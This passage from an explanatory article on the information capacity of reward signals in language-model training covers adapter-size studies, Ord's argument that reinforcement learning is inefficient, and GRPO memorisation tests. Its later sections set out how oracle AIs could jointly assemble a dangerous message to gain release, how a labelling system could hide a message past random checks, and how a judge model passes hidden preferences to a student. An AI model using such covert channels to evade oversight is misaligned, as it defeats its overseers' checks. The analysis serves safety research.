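where I(G; R) is the information that the change contains about the rule, given everything the model has learned so far. If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂ B. With right/wrong marks, this comes to about one bit per answer, however long the answer and however large the model.

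Thinking Machines Lab used this to calculate how much information the marks in whole training runs could supply. Its run on the MATH problems had about 10,000 questions with 32 answers each, so the marks supplied at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so its 5.3 million marks supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. The true amounts are smaller, because a mark carries a full bit only when the policy is right half the time. If only 1% of the answers in the MATH run had been right, the limit would have been about 26,000 bits.

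If a model learns so little from its marks, a very small change to it should be enough to store what it learns. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra parameters called an adapter. An adapter's size depends on its rank. The smallest standard adapter, rank 1, has 3 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, less than 0.04% of the model. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so this adapter could hold about 6 million bits.

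On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reinforcement learning with the rank-1 adapter reached the same accuracy as training the whole model. In supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce written examples, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. These results fit the argument, but they would also make sense if mathematics training required only a simple change to the model.

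Other kinds of reinforcement learning can extract more information from each attempt than this limit allows, for example by training the system to predict what it will observe. The limit also applies only to information about what the verifier rewards, not to the content of the answers that the marks reinforce.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter far smaller. Each number they trained controls the strength of a fixed random change to the model, and many layers share the same numbers. With only 13 of these numbers, trained on right/wrong marks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K. The verifier gave about 90,000 marks in training, but the adapter could hold only 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

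The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two figures for accuracy before training. The text gives 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table that takes its starting figures from another study gives 88.2%, which makes the gain about 3 points. Harder tests give better evidence of a real improvement. Over six sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter, although the 40.3% and 55.2% figures also come from the other study.

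Supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K. With 120 numbers it reached 84%, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every word of the example solutions, including details irrelevant to the problem. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, so the marks are the only new information it receives.

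A few bits can have a large effect when they select something that already exists. Ten bits are enough to identify one long book in a library of 1,024, but not to specify its text. If a policy already answers a question correctly with probability q, the smallest change that makes it always right has a KL divergence of log₂(1/q) bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%. A habit that helps with every question, such as working in smaller steps, needs to be learned only once.

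Morris and colleagues suggest that their model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. This fits their findings that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, and that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, as Wu and colleagues suspected when random marks improved Qwen's performance. All the tests were in mathematics, so a model might need a much larger change in a subject it knows less well.

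### Whether learning from marks is too inefficient

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that training on marks wastes computing. In ordinary training on text, a model predicts each token and then learns what it was, which supplies about 3 bits of information per token for most of the training. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives one mark, and Ord guesses that the figure is closer to a million for AI agents on long tasks. He estimates that training on marks provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as training on text for the same amount of computing.

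Marks are also least informative when the policy has the most to learn. An example is a question with one right answer, where we can either show the policy that answer or mark its own attempt.

| Policy's chance of giving the right answer | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a right/wrong mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

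Developers can avoid much of this problem by first training the model on text and then choosing questions it gets right about half the time. They can also give partial credit, so that each score can carry more than one bit of information.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Bits also differ in value. Whether a program works is nearly always worth knowing, unlike the exact wording of a hasty website comment. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning can produce great skill in the areas developers train, but fewer unplanned abilities in other areas than training on text did.

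Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from benchmark scores for OpenAI's reasoning models that developers must use 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

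Low information per answer cannot fully explain Ord's estimate either. If marks were always 10,000 times less informative than text, training on them would take more computing from the start, but each tenfold increase in computing could still help as much as the last. Diminishing returns require the information per unit of computing to fall during training. It does fall when answers grow longer, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, because the model then writes more text for each mark.

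### Secrets that reward training did not store

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured what supervised training and GRPO each leave in a model. They used each method to train the same small adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, going through the same 2,000 questions three times. Most questions asked for one item from a personnel record in the prompt, so the model only had to read. They also planted secrets. One question asked for a certain user's code, which was 49, but no record in the prompt contained it, so the model could answer only if the adapter had stored the code.

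A random two-digit code contains about 6.6 bits and the eight-digit codes in this study contained 26.4. The researchers counted how many of these bits the adapter had stored by comparing the probability it gave the right code with that of a random guess:

stored bits = max(0, log₂ N + log₂ P(right code)),

where N is the number of possible codes. If N is 100 and the model gives the right code a probability of 0.5, it has stored 5.6 of the 6.6 bits.

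Supervised training and GRPO both reached 100% accuracy on ordinary record questions. Supervised training also stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none of the bits in either.

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. The policy never wrote any of the eight-digit secrets, so those secrets never earned a reward. For each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the training set, the policy wrote 1,536 answers, and at most ten of them were right. The probability of the right code rose slightly, and it rose most for the secret that the policy had guessed ten times. But it never exceeded the probability of a random guess, so it counted as zero under the measure.

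GRPO does store answers that the policy often writes, because when the policy writes a right answer and gets a mark of 1, it becomes more likely to write that whole answer again. In a second task, three-digit addition, the model was right 77% of the time before training and about 94% of the time after either supervised training or GRPO. Tan and colleagues measured how much the adapter had stored about particular sums by comparing its predictions on the training sums with its predictions on new ones, then subtracting the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. Supervised training had stored roughly 193 bits about its 2,000 examples, and GRPO had stored roughly 57.

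The zero result for planted secrets depends on the set-up. Tan and colleagues tested one very small model on synthetic tasks and marked each answer only as right or wrong. With a separate mark for each digit, a policy could work out an eight-digit code one digit at a time, in at most 80 guesses. Longer training might also have allowed it to find the two-digit codes. The result suggests that an oracle giving all-or-nothing marks can hardly teach a policy a particular long string that it would never write by chance. Such marks can still make a policy much more likely to do something it already does occasionally.

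### Many safe answers, one dangerous message

People can also combine many verdicts themselves, without training a model on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but who have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. The operators might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

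Splitting an answer between two oracles is safe if the operators can check the first half on its own. They run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before doing the same with the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the oracles may do better by each supplying half of a dangerous message that leads to their release. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions divide into small parts whose answers people can check separately.

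A computer program does not divide in this way. An operator could extract one from a yes/no oracle by asking whether its first bit is a 1, then its second, and so on. A one-megabyte program would take 8 million one-bit answers. Nobody can tell whether the 500th bit is right without the rest of the program, and running the finished program could be as dangerous as running one that the oracle had written freely. Operators therefore need to limit the total length of the answers they combine before they can check them, as well as the length of each answer.

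Companies that use AI for bulk labelling would quickly exceed any such limit. Idahl and colleagues labelled 500 million documents in one afternoon, with 17 ratings or choices for each. At one bit per label, that is about a gigabyte. Most of that capacity couldn't carry a hidden message, because the document largely determines the right label. A system could hide a message only in labels where nobody would recognise a wrong choice.

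Random checks reduce that room further. Suppose a system changes 1,000 labels to encode a message and people check 1% of all labels. The chance that they check none of the changed ones is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it changes only 100, the chance is 37%. The checks also fail if all the changes are in borderline cases, where either label looks reasonable. Asking a second model would help only if it did not share the first one's biases, and the nine judges in Kohli's panel mostly shared the same biases.

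Counting bits also leaves out how much depends on each answer. An oracle that chooses between two widely used software packages sends one bit. If only the oracle knows that one of the packages has a serious security flaw, that bit could determine whether an attacker can later break into the system.

### Hidden preferences in a judge's labels

A judge's verdicts may also carry information unrelated to what it was asked to judge. Earlier, Cloud and colleagues found that when a model told to love a certain animal wrote lists of numbers, another model trained on those lists came to prefer the same animal, although the lists never mentioned it. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge could pass on a preference without writing anything that the other model would read.

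The student, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge was a second copy of the same model, with instructions that it loved cats, for example. The researchers gave each continuation c the score

log P(c | loves cats) − log P(c | no preference),

which shows how much more likely the judge was to write it because of the instructions. They labelled the continuation with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, and then trained the student on up to 30,000 such pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained another copy with the labels reversed. Finally, they asked both students to choose a favourite from five animals, in 50 differently worded questions.

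The table shows how often the student with the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the student with reversed labels did. With no effect, the figure should average 50%.

| How the judge chose | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers computed the score above | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Judge compared two lists, with its bias from instructions only | 0% | 12% | 34% |
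| Judge compared two lists, with its bias from training and instructions | 2% | 84% | 62% |

The computed scores passed on a preference for cats and lions but hardly any for pandas. On the study's preference scale, the gap between the two students was 13.3 for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas. When the judge compared lists as an ordinary judge would, the results were inconsistent and often in the wrong direction.

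These percentages are less certain than they look, because the 50 questions are nearly the same and the study appears to compare only one pair of students for each figure. A small accidental difference between the two students could shift most of the answers in the same direction, which may also explain the 0%.

Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel of one bit per comparison, which is true of the label on a given pair. But in the main experiment, the judge's scores also determined which two of the five lists formed the pair. There are 20 ways to choose a preferred and a rejected list from five, so the judge's choice could convey up to 4.3 bits per prompt.

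In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a larger test with GRPO. Two small student models, one Llama and one Qwen, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. Each student's judge was a copy of that student's original model, instructed or trained to have a favourite animal. It scored each list by the log-probability that it would write that list itself. Each experiment compared pairs of students that differed only in their judge's favourite animal, such as sloth or lemur, and most experiments used 8 to 24 pairs.

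The researchers planned 48 experiments and dropped two because the students wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference clearly moved towards its judge's animal. The effects were small, with a typical shift changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired students. The animal that students named in their written answers changed in only two experiments, and those changes could be due to chance, given how many experiments the researchers checked.

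Kim and Choi also found how the preference passed from judge to student. A judge that preferred sloths tended to give higher scores to invented words that shared letters with "sloth". When judges scored numbers, each animal preference made them favour slightly larger or smaller ones. In two experiments, the researchers trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores, and the effect disappeared. Replacing the scores with their rank order made no detectable difference. Ranking eight lists conveys at most 15.3 bits, less than two per list, so passing on the preference did not require finely graded scores.

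A judge from the other model family produced no clear effect in any of the 46 experiments, and neither did larger judges in 16 further tests. These judges also favoured certain lists because of their animal, but not the lists that would have shifted this student's preference. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by using a judge from a different model, though the tests could have missed small effects.

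More worrying traits could pass from judge to student in the same way. In 12 further experiments, the researchers compared judges told they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive with judges told they loved being polite, gentle or neutral. By the end of training, the student's description of its own manner had clearly moved towards its judge's trait in four experiments and away from it in two. Students' choices between the two traits moved towards the judge's by at most one percentage point.

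Lists of invented words or random numbers have no right answer, so a judge's hidden preferences can influence the scores unusually freely. An exact checker has no such freedom because its rule determines every score. Ordinary grading falls somewhere in between. Neither study told its judge that the scores would train another model. A capable oracle that knew this could choose scores for their effect on that model, and nobody has measured how much more it could pass on.
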